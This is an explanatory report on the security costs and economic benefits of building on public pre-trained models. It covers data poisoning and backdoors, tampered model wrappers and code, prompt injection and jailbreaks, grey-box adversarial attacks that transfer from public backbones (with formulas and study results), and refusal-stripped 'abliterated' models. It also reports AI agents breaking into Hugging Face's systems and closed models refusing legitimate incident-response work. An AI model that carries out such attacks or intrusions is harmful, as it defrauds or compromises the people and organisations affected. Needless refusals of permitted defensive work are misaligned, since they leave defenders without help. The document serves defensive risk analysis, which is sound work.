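# Relying on public pre-trained models: what organisations gain, how they are exposed to attack, and how to weigh the two

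## Public pre-trained models and the ways they can be attacked

A pre-trained model is a machine-learning model that one organisation has trained on a large, general dataset and that others can adapt to their own tasks. Many are public, meaning anyone can download them from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people share models. Companies and public bodies build products on them because training a comparable model from scratch costs more than most can afford. Attackers can download and study the same models, and can upload their own for others to use.

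An insurer that wants software to sort photographs of damaged cars by severity may have only a few thousand labelled photographs, too few to teach a model from scratch what shadows, reflections and car doors look like. It can instead download an image model that another organisation has already trained on millions of pictures. This earlier training, called pre-training, often needs no human labels. For example, the developer might have the model restore the colours of a grey picture or put the shuffled pieces of an image back in order. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For each position *s* in a text, the training program computes −log *p*(*x*ₛ | *x*₁ … *x*ₛ₋₁), which is small when the model gave the actual next token a high probability. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the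 total smaller.

The insurer then fine-tunes the model, which means continuing the training from the downloaded weights on its own photographs. The downloaded model, called a backbone in computer vision, turns each photograph into a list of numbers called a representation. The insurer adds a small classifier that maps this list to "minor", "serious" or "total loss", and may train only the classifier or adjust the backbone as well. To answer claimants' letters, it can fine-tune a public language model, which the developer has often already trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In both cases, the downloaded model is the public base and the result is the insurer's fine-tuned model.

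### Open-weight and open-source models

Most downloadable models are only open-weight, though people often call any downloadable model "open source". *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight language model as one that comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Someone who has these can look at every intermediate calculation and compute gradients, which show how a tiny change to each part of the input would change the output. However, they cannot see what the model learned from, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that no outsider can reproduce the model without its training code and data.

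The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition of open-source AI. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and the developer must release its parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, though *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes this concession as still contested. Few of the best-known commercial models meet the definition. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) give OLMo as an example of open-source AI and list Llama, Mixtral and Granite as non-compliant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta's Llama models have restrictive licences and come with code for running them but not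 for training them.

Attackers can more easily compute an input that fools a model when they have its weights, which both open-weight and open-source releases include. The additional material in an open-source release mostly helps the defender, who can at least ask where the training data came from and how the developer filtered it. This scrutiny is limited, because nobody can read millions or billions of training examples by hand.

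### From training to use

An attacker's first opportunity comes before the insurer has heard of the model. Developers gather much of their training data from the web, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes one way to exploit this in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). The publisher of a dataset distributes a list of web addresses, an attacker buys some of the domains on it, and everyone who later collects the dataset downloads the attacker's content. Planting content this way is called data poisoning. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a particular sticker on a bumper might make the insurer's model assess any scratch as a total loss. A malicious developer could also build a backdoor into the model directly.

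At the next stage, uploading, an attacker can publish their own model or an altered copy of a respected one. The attacker does not have to change the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who takes a harmless model, alters its metadata and its wrapper (the code that surrounds the model and passes inputs to it), and re-uploads the bundle so that users take it for an official release. Under the right conditions, the wrapper changes the model's behaviour. Comparing the weights with the original's would not reveal the attack, because they are identical.

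The insurer's engineer picks a repository by its name, and therefore needs a way to establish who made the model, what it was made from, and whether anyone has changed it since. A verifiable record of these facts is called the model's provenance. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes whenever the file changes, shows whether the engineer has the same file that the publisher posted, but it gives no assurance about the publisher.

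Loading the model onto a computer brings risks that have little to do with machine learning. Some model files can run code as soon as someone opens them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that a repository can contain separate code that runs when the model loads, and that a tampered tokenizer can change how the system splits dangerous strings. Attackers can also get in through the libraries around the model. In 2022, a compromised dependency of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, let attackers copy SSH keys, which engineers use to log in to other machines. An attacker who gets in this way may gain the insurer's files and network access, which can be worth more to them than causing a wrong damage estimate.

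During fine-tuning, the insurer's own data becomes a target. A fraudster who knows that the company trains on past claims could submit new ones to get doctored photographs into the training set. Engineers also download adapters, small sets of additional weights that change a model's behaviour without altering the base model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats these shared adapters as a supply chain with its own security problems. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) studies tampered model code that makes a model memorise secrets in its fine-tuning data, such as passwords, so that the attacker can later extract them with ordinary queries.

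Finally, once the system is in use, the attacker can work through its inputs. A claimant can submit an adversarial example, a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice but in a way that makes the model give the wrong answer. The equivalent attack on the insurer's language model might be a jailbreak, an input that makes the model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a repair invoice that the model follows when it reads the invoice. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. Other attackers query a model to find out whether a particular person's records were in its training data.

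### What the attacker knows

The success of an attack on a working system depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model's architecture, training data and training settings. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks because they show the worst that could happen. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and observe its outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker's knowledge falls somewhere between the two.

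Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, define the grey-box category more precisely. They describe a fine-tuned image model by four components: the dataset *D* used to tune it, its final weights *W*, the public backbone *B* it started from, and the tuning method *F*, which includes how many layers the firm retrained. A white-box attacker knows all four, a black-box attacker knows none, and a grey-box attacker knows at least *B*. The insurer faces a grey-box attacker if it keeps its tuned weights and photographs secret but its backbone is publicly known.

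What an attacker knows about a model is separate from whether they can query it, and papers combine the two differently. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) gives its grey-box attacker query access to the target and details of the base model, the fine-tuning method and the size of the dataset. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has the public base model but cannot query the fine-tuned model while preparing the attack, a condition they call "no-box". Both attackers count as grey-box because they have partial knowledge that includes the base model.

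An attacker can target the insurer's model without having its weights, because the model was fine-tuned from a public base, and fine-tuning usually leaves much of the base's internal representation in place. The attacker can run the public base and use its gradients to find a small alteration that moves a photograph's representation far from where it started, then submit the altered photograph with a claim. If the insurer's model still represents pictures much as the base does, the alteration will mislead it too. An attack transfers when it is computed on one model and succeeds against another. Arakelyan and colleagues found that attacks built from the backbone alone came close to white-box attacks in effectiveness, and Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks transferred best from a model's own base.

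Preparing the attack on their own computer also lets the attacker keep it hidden from the target. A black-box attacker has to learn by trial and error on the live system. Arakelyan and colleagues report that such methods take between 1,000 and 100,000 queries, while NIST says that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000. Even a few hundred nearly identical photographs of one bumper ought to attract attention at an insurer that keeps logs, whereas the grey-box attacker might send only one. However, the grey-box attacker cannot be sure that the attack will work. Arakelyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who concluded that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will transfer to an unseen model in a black-box setting. This uncertainty deters a fraudster who faces an investigation after one failed attempt, but matters much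 less to someone who can try again under a new name.

The insurer could keep the name of its base secret, which would push the attacker back towards the black-box case, but it is unclear how long the secret would last. *Stemma* (2026) presents a way of testing whether one language model descends from another using queries alone. The test works because derived models often inherit fine-grained patterns in how the base divides inputs among possible answers, and an independently trained model is less likely to share them. The test is meant for people checking a model's lineage, but an attacker with query access could use it to check the insurer's model against a list of popular bases. The attacker might guess wrong, because the rules of thumb in existing methods of this kind lack rigorous statistical guarantees, according to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026). But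 an attacker can tolerate some wrong guesses, so the insurer would do better to plan as if its base were known.

### Measuring exposure against an alternative

Hintersdorf and Struppek (2023) gave an early general statement of this tradeoff in *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, a summary of an overview they wrote with Kristian Kersting at the Technical University of Darmstadt. They argued that public weights and architectures give attackers an advantage, but added that every attack they discussed is also possible to some extent without full access, though harder. In the later conference version, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting list four drawbacks of public models, including hidden backdoors and leaks of private training data, and five advantages, including outside auditing and faster development. They conclude that for large models the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

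This is now mainly of historical interest. The overview did not measure how much harder the attacks become when the weights are private, and its conclusion is about whether publishing models is good for the field as a whole. The insurer only has to decide whether to use a public model for claims. It shares in the general benefits of openness either way, but it and its customers bear the cost of a successful fraud.

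A more useful method comes from the debate about a different danger, the misuse of open models for things like cyberattacks and bioweapons. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed assessing marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what already exists. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), their framework asks the analyst to specify the threat, examine the risk and defences that exist without open models, give evidence of what releasing the weights adds, consider how hard the added risk is to defend against, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

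An organisation can use the same steps to decide which model to build on. The insurer has to guard against claimants who submit doctored photographs, and it faces some of that threat whatever model it picks. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the face-recognition service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks, by people using masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. Researchers also examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. They did not need a copy of the model's weights to do this, so that sort of fraud does not result from choosing a public model.

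To judge how much risk the public base adds, the insurer has to compare it with the other options it really has. One is a closed model, which a provider runs and the insurer reaches only through a service. Attackers can still send such a model adversarial photographs, and the insurer has to trust the provider with its customers' data. Another is to train a model privately, if the insurer can find the money and enough pictures. Attackers would then have no copy of the base, but they could still use black-box attacks and poisoned claims. The last is to use no model and have human assessors look at every photograph, as insurers did before, though a competent forgery can fool an assessor too. For a fair comparison, the insurer has to assume the same task and the same precautions for each option. For example, if it assumes that a person reviews every large claim with a closed model, it should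 assume the same with a public one.

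## What organisations gain by reusing a public model

An organisation that starts from a public model avoids most of the cost of training, needs fewer labelled examples and can begin sooner. A closed service offers much the same benefits, because its model has also already been trained. Having the weights mainly gives the organisation more control over where its data goes, how far it can change the model and how long it can keep a particular version. Open models are also cheaper to run on average, although some closed models are cheaper still.

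### Training cost, labelled data and time

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, report that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes an investment of hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Much of this pays for computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If a graphics processor sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 5,000 of them would need about a month. Anyone who downloads Kimi K2.5 gets the trained model without paying for that computing. However, the insurer would never have trained such a model to answer claimants' letters, so it saves only the cost of the smaller model it would have trained instead.

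The insurer still has to adapt the model, but this can be cheap. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way of making the small adapters that engineers add to a base model. It leaves each original matrix of weights *W* alone and adds a correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Here *B* and *A* are narrow matrices, and training changes only those. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the correction has rank 8, the engineer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Nagle and Yue describe the resulting performance as comparable to full fine-tuning. The total computation falls by a smaller proportion, because the computer still has to run the whole model on every training example.

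The insurer can manage with a few thousand labelled photographs for a similar reason. If the backbone turns each photograph into 768 numbers, a simple classifier that sorts them into three classes has only 2,307 weights to train. Without a pre-trained backbone, the insurer would have to train millions of weights on the same photographs. The backbone saves more labels when the insurer's photographs closely resemble its training images. A backbone trained on everyday photographs should help more with car doors than with X-rays.

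A general-purpose closed model can also reduce the need for labels. The engineer can describe the three classes in words and have the model classify a photograph without further training, but still needs some labelled photographs to check the answers.

Both options let the insurer skip the weeks or months of pre-training. A closed service is often quicker to set up, since the engineer needs little more than an account and some code, whereas running a model in-house means finding, installing and securing the hardware. The insurer can also avoid that delay with an open model by paying another company to host it. Nagle and Yue did not measure the labels saved or the time to deployment, and they excluded fine-tuned models, so their estimates of savings below cover only the price of running a model.

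### Running cost

Once a developer releases a model's weights, any company with enough computers can sell access to the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. A closed model's owner decides who may sell it and usually sets the price. Nagle and Yue report that 16 companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5 there. Five providers offered Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

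The two economists collected OpenRouter's prices and usage from May to September 2025. Weighted by usage, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million input tokens and closed models $1.86. These averages exclude output tokens, which cost more. In November 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 and $10 per million output tokens. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

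Despite the price difference, customers sent about 80% of their tokens to closed models. Nagle and Yue estimated what this cost them by identifying, week by week, closed models that had an open rival with a higher test score and a lower price. Moving all use of those closed models to the better open ones would have cut spending by about 70%. They applied this percentage to the whole 2025 market, estimated at $35.1 billion, to get their widely reported figure of $24.8 billion in possible savings.

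This figure is a poor guide to what a particular organisation would save. It leaves out the cost of switching. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that this cost can be significant, because companies build and refine whole systems around one model. The figure also relies on OpenRouter, which handles about 1% of the market, being representative of the rest. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have good reasons to pay more, such as wanting an established provider they can hold liable or valuing qualities that the tests do not measure.

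In the same paper, Nagle and Yue estimate that total spending on OpenRouter would rise by only 1.0–3.5% if existing users of open models had to move to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. The rise is small partly because few people were using open models, and partly because many open models had closed alternatives, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite series, that were cheaper than the popular closed models. An organisation should therefore compare an open model with the cheapest closed one that can do the job, because comparing it with the average closed model exaggerates the saving.

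The paper's acknowledgements name no funder, but Nagle has an interest in the subject. He is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software and carried out a separate study of open-source AI in 2025. The foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025) describes that study as commissioned by Meta, the developer of Llama. The market estimate came from Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter.

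Adoption has changed a great deal since the study. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on an investor's blog, reports that by mid-2026 open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers sent to models identifiable as open or closed. OpenRouter makes it unusually easy to switch models, so this share probably overstates how far companies in general have moved to open-weight models.

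Price per token is also an imperfect measure of what a task costs, because one model may need many more tokens than another to finish it. Infosecurity Magazine reported a test from November 2026 in which A Security, an Israeli company, ran its own system for finding software vulnerabilities with different models. Each confirmed vulnerability cost $0.81 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, about a twelfth of the $9.54 it cost with the cheapest closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. GLM 5.3, also open-weight, cost slightly more than Gemini, at $10.49. The most expensive closed model cost $31.85. These figures cover only part of the system, and the company calculated GLM's cost from list prices but used recorded spending for the others.

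All these prices come from companies that host models for others. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines pays for hardware and staff whether it uses them or not. If those cost *F* dollars a month, each million tokens costs *c* dollars in electricity and other running expenses, and a service charges *p* dollars per million, then running the model in-house becomes cheaper above

*N* = *F* / (*p* − *c*) million tokens a month.

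Suppose the insurer would spend $20,000 a month on machines and part of an engineer's time, leaving aside electricity. It would break even against the average closed price of $1.86 per million tokens at about 10.8 billion tokens a month, which is 5.4 million letters at 2,000 tokens for each letter and its reply. It would need about eight times as many letters to break even against the average price of a hosted open model. Few insurers get that much post, so most would need a reason other than cost to run a large language model themselves. The damage classifier is easier to justify on cost because it may be small enough to run on a computer the insurer already owns.

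### How far open models trail closed ones

The saving is worth little if the cheaper model cannot do the work. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and 7 points.

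A lag of four months means that open models have reached a score that closed models first reached four months earlier. They may take more or less time than that to match today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures the lag in a similar way on a different index, by counting the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model reaching it. In June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the closed model Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. No open model had reached that score, so the lag at 60 could not yet be calculated.

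The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's running list of its research, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 estimate that open models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity. General-purpose tests may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public tests miss many of the most impressive recent improvements in closed models. However, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its growth.

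For the insurer, the size of the lag matters less than whether the open model is good enough. If a closed model from early 2026 could answer claimants' letters well, an open model that matches it today can too, and the insurer can test this on old letters before adopting the model. The lag matters more to a company defending its network, because its opponents may be using the newest models.

### Control over data, behaviour and version

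When an organisation runs an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody else has to see its data. Eastwood quotes Nagle's answer to companies that fear an open model would make their private data public: "Your data's never leaving your servers." The same is true of a model trained abroad if it is run locally and the surrounding software does not send anything out.

The insurer gets this gain only if it runs an open-weight model in-house. If it uses DeepSeek through a hosting company, it sends its customers' letters to that company, much as it would send them to OpenAI. It therefore cannot have both the low hosted prices that Nagle and Yue measured and the privacy of its own servers. A closed provider may promise in a contract not to keep or train on the data, which may satisfy a regulator, but the insurer still has to trust the provider.

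Running a model privately can also require a lot of hardware. Callahan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face's AI Security Team Couldn't Use AI to Investigate* that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, storing the model would take ten processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and processing text would take additional memory. Smaller models need far less. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models from a year or less earlier.

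Having the weights also lets an organisation change the model however it likes. It can retrain every layer, compress the model to run on cheaper machines, or combine it with someone else's adapter. Some closed providers offer fine-tuning as a service, but they decide which models and methods are available and keep the result on their own computers. An open-weight model's licence may still limit what users can do with it. Epoch AI classes Gemma 4 as restricted, for example, but Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted. Anyone who can modify a model can also remove its refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search of Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for models with their refusals stripped out, returns more than 8,000 results.

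Finally, the organisation can keep a downloaded model for as long as it can store it. This is useful because people adapt their systems to a model's quirks. If the insurer has spent months refining its prompts and checking the replies, a new version could undo some of that work even if it is better on average. Closed providers also sell dated versions that stay the same for a time, but the provider decides when to withdraw them. If a hosting company stops offering a version of an open model, the insurer can take its copy to another host. However, an old version will still have its faults until someone in the organisation fixes them.

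### The security argument for open models

Many companies also believe that open models make organisations safer. Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter to American policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July 2026, which Nvidia hosts. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, had signed by the time the letter had more than 70 signatories. Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) listed more than 270 by 3 August.

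The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, and that defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. When a model's weights are public, many teams can look for its weaknesses and develop safeguards, instead of relying on the developer to do so. Closed models can also be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and if everyone depends on a few of them, one failure affects many organisations at once. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot recall a model once it is released, and modified versions are difficult to trace.

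The letter contains no measurements to support these claims, and many of the signatories would profit if policymakers accepted them. Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on, while Together AI and Fireworks AI host such models for customers. Anthropic, which sells closed models and has the opposite interest, did not sign (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and considered the opposite "at least as likely", according to CBS News. Defenders may benefit from having open models whether or not outside inspection makes those models safer, and there is at least one well-documented case of such a benefit.

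Earlier that month, AI agents had broken into part of Hugging Face's systems, and its security team had to review more than 17,000 logged events to work out what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried closed models through commercial services. The team's requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work.

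The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. It used the model to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days. Neither the attack data nor the credentials in the logs left its systems. OpenAI, whose models turned out to be behind the attack, confirms that Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing events with open models when the two companies made contact.

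Hugging Face is not a neutral source, since its business is distributing open models and it was among the first to sign the letter. It also had the hardware and expertise to set up a very large model during an emergency, which the insurer probably would not have. Hugging Face did not publish a check of GLM-5.2's conclusions against those of human investigators, so its account is better evidence that the model was available and useful than that it was accurate.

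Hugging Face advises security teams to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to vet it before they need it. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, gave similar advice in its notice about the attack. Hugging Face does not treat the episode as a reason to remove safety measures from closed models. Closed providers could solve part of the problem by verifying incident responders and relaxing the filters for them, and a hosting company could have offered GLM-5.2 without those filters. But in either case, Hugging Face would have had to send stolen credentials and details of its own weaknesses to another company while still dealing with a break-in.

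## Using a public model to fool classifiers built on it

The public weights that let the insurer run a model privately also let a fraudster prepare adversarial photographs on their own computer. In experiments, such photographs fooled fine-tuned classifiers between about 1% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on how the engineers tuned the model and whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer will do.

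### Why fine-tuning leaves sensitive features in place

Each number in a representation is a feature that responds to some pattern in the picture, such as an edge or a texture. Some features change a lot when the pixels change slightly. Fine-tuning does little to remove this sensitivity, because it adjusts the weights only to reduce errors on the insurer's photographs, which contain no adversarial alterations. A feature can help to tell a dent from a reflection and still be easy for an attacker to manipulate.

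The tuning method also limits how far the backbone can change. If the insurer trains only a new classifier, the backbone is "frozen" and stays identical to the public copy. The classifier receives only the backbone's representation of each picture, so it cannot distinguish two pictures with the same representation, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*. If an attacker could give a picture of a scratched bumper exactly the same representation as a picture of a wrecked car, the classifier would have to give both the same answer, whatever its weights.

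LoRA also leaves the original weights in place. Even when an engineer retrains every layer, training starts from the public weights, and the final weights stay close to them if training is short or takes small steps.

### The backbone attack

The attack that Arakelyan and colleagues built from the backbone alone does not aim at any particular wrong answer. The attacker measures how far the image's representation has moved with

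*L* = 1 − cos(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′))

Here *x* is the original image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, *x*′ is the altered image, and *f*(*x*) is the public backbone's representation of *x*. The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers *u* and *v* is cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|). It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *L* therefore ranges from 0, when the representation's direction is unchanged, to 2, when it is reversed.

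The attacker increases *L* in small steps:

*x*′ₜ₊₁ = Proj(*x*′ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*L*))

Here *x*′ₜ is the altered image after *t* steps. The gradient ∇*L* shows how *L* would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and *α* is the size of the step. Proj moves any pixel that has changed by more than *ε* from its original value back to that limit, and keeps every value between 0 and 1. If *ε* is 8/255, a common choice in this research, no pixel can change by more than about 3% of its range. The attacker starts by adding a small random change to the image, because when *x*′ equals *x*, *L* is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

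A toy encoder with two inputs shows why such an attack fools some classifiers and not others. The encoder multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 1, so *x* = (0.05, 0.2) has the representation (0.5, 0.2). The inputs can be negative, unlike pixel values. With *ε* = 0.1, the attacker can change *x* to *x*′ = (−0.05, 0.1), whose representation is (−0.5, 0.1). The cosine similarity between the two representations is about −0.84, so *L* is about 1.84, the largest value possible within this bound. Lowering both inputs by 0.1 lowered the first feature by 1 and the second by 0.1.

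Suppose two firms have built classifiers on this encoder. Each classifier multiplies the two features by its own weights, adds the results and outputs "minor damage" if the total is positive.

| Classifier | Weights | Score for *x* | Score for *x*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4 |
| B | (0.1, 1) | 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 | −0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05 |

Classifier A changes its answer because it gives full weight to the feature that the encoder magnifies. Its score falls by 1.1, from 0.7 to -0.4. Classifier B multiplies that feature by 0.1, which cancels the magnification, so its score falls by only 0.2 and stays positive. Even an attacker who knew B's weights could not lower its score further within this bound.

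The attacker in this example cannot see either firm's weights, and has to hope that the target relies on the features that are easiest to manipulate. The target often does, since engineers choose a backbone for its useful features and seldom check how easily an attacker could change them.

### What the 2025 study found

To test the attack, Arakelyan and colleagues trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones. They used four datasets, two with small pictures of everyday things and two with pictures of pets and flowers. For each classifier, they added one or three new layers to the backbone, then trained either those layers alone or all the weights. They took each classifier in turn as the target and attacked it with images computed on proxies, their term for other classifiers made from the same backbone. Some proxies shared the target's dataset but not its tuning method, and others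 the reverse. This let them compare which knowledge helps an attacker. They made about 20,000 comparisons.

Knowing whether the target's owner had retrained all the weights or only the new layers helped the attacker most. Knowing the dataset helped second most, and knowing the number of new layers hardly helped. Attacks on classifiers with frozen backbones succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks, but proxies were much less useful when the owner had retrained all the weights. The backbone attack, which uses no proxy, transferred better than almost all the attacks that used one. This is probably because a proxy contains the attacker's guesses about the target, and a wrong guess can harm the attack more than no guess.

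The researchers also gave the attacker proxies made with the same recipe as the target, except for the number of images processed at a time. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as attacks using these proxies. The researchers conclude that having the backbone's weights is equivalent to knowing everything else about how the owner trained the target. But they made the proxies from the same backbone, so the experiment shows only that the recipe adds little for someone who already has the backbone.

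Their main claim is that the backbone attack beats a strong black-box attack and approaches a white-box one. The comparison with the black-box attack is unfair because they chose a method that works by random search and allowed it only 10 queries per image. They call this a sizeable budget, but also say that such methods usually need 1,000 queries or more. A limit of about 10 attempts might be realistic for an attacker targeting an insurer that lets each claimant submit only a few photographs. For a system that answers queries freely, the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is more dangerous.

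The comparison with white-box attacks is more informative, because the white-box attacker used the same kind of step-by-step search and had no such handicap. But the paper gives these results only as average differences in charts and does not state the value of *ε*, so a reader cannot tell how visible the alterations were. It also counts every wrong answer to an altered picture as a success, even if the classifier would have got the unaltered picture wrong.

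### Earlier attacks on fine-tuned classifiers

Wang and colleagues had shown the basic weakness seven years before. They took pairs of pictures and altered one until its representation inside the public model resembled the other's. This is a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. They also measured how often the target classifier gave any wrong answer.

| Task | Layers retrained | Chosen wrong answer | Any wrong answer |
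|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Last of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | Last of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Last 6 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | All 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

These results suggest that retraining more layers protects a model, although the tasks also differ in their public bases, numbers of classes and permitted distortion. In another test in the same paper, however, Wang and colleagues followed a PyTorch tutorial to build a classifier that tells ants from bees. They retrained every layer, and the targeted attack still succeeded 87.4% of the time. Their explanation is that the tutorial's short training at a low learning rate barely changed the weights. With only two classes, any wrong answer is also the attacker's chosen one, so this result should be compared with the 37.25% for flowers rather than the 1.1%, but the difference is still large. Retraining every layer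 therefore does not guarantee that a model has moved far from its base.

Wang and colleagues also found a way to identify the public model, or backbone, behind a classifier whose owner keeps it secret. The attacker looks for an image that makes a candidate backbone output all zeros. A classifier on that frozen backbone computes its scores as *Wr* + *b*, where *r* is the representation, *W* the classifier's weights and *b* a constant for each class. When *r* is zero, only the constants are left, and these were nearly equal across classes. If the classifier uses a different backbone, the same image gives uneven scores. Across seven classifiers, the Gini coefficient of the scores, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, was at most 0.058 for the right backbone and at least 0.443 for wrong ones. The test took about ten queries per candidate. It failed on classifiers with more retrained layers, which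 were also harder to attack.

Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, showed that the attacker does not need to know what the target classifies. They used a public model together with its original classifier, which sorts pictures into the categories of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They altered each picture until the public model favoured a category it had previously ranked lower, then gave the altered picture to a different classifier on a frozen backbone. That classifier's error rate rose from 22.10% to 66.19%, but random noise of the same strength raised it to 44.38%, so the attack's design accounts for only about half of the additional errors.

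By 2024, retraining every layer looked like much weaker protection. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) attacked vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and represent each patch by a token. Their method lowers the average cosine similarity between the original tokens and the altered ones. It first attacks the model's earliest layer, and if the similarity stays above 0.25, it finds the four most vulnerable later layers and attacks those together. With *ε* at 10/255, the average error rate across three public models and ten datasets was 93.11% for fully retrained models and about 95% for models tuned with LoRA or with AdaptFormer, another method that adds small trainable parts.

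The contrast with Wang and colleagues' flower classifier is partly due to a stronger attack, different models and different limits on how much the pictures could be altered. Zheng and colleagues also counted every error as a success, including mistakes the classifier would have made without the attack. Some combinations of public model and task resisted the attack much better. A fully retrained model that reads house numbers misread only 37.09% of altered pictures when it was built on DINO, a public model trained without labels. But on a ten-class dataset, classifiers built on two of the three public models had error rates of about 90% under attack, the same as random guessing.

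The damage extended beyond image classification. When the target's task was to mark which object each pixel belonged to, its score on the standard measure of overlap fell from 48.13 to 15.54.

### Text classifiers

An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount *ε*, so attacks on text swap characters, replace words with synonyms or rephrase sentences. They make a classifier choose the wrong label, which is a simpler aim than a jailbreak. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) tested ten pairs of models from Hugging Face, each a model and a fine-tuned version of it. They used six attack methods and sentences from four collections of English reviews. Of the samples on which an attack fooled the original model, an average of 78.57% also yielded a successful attack on the fine-tuned one.

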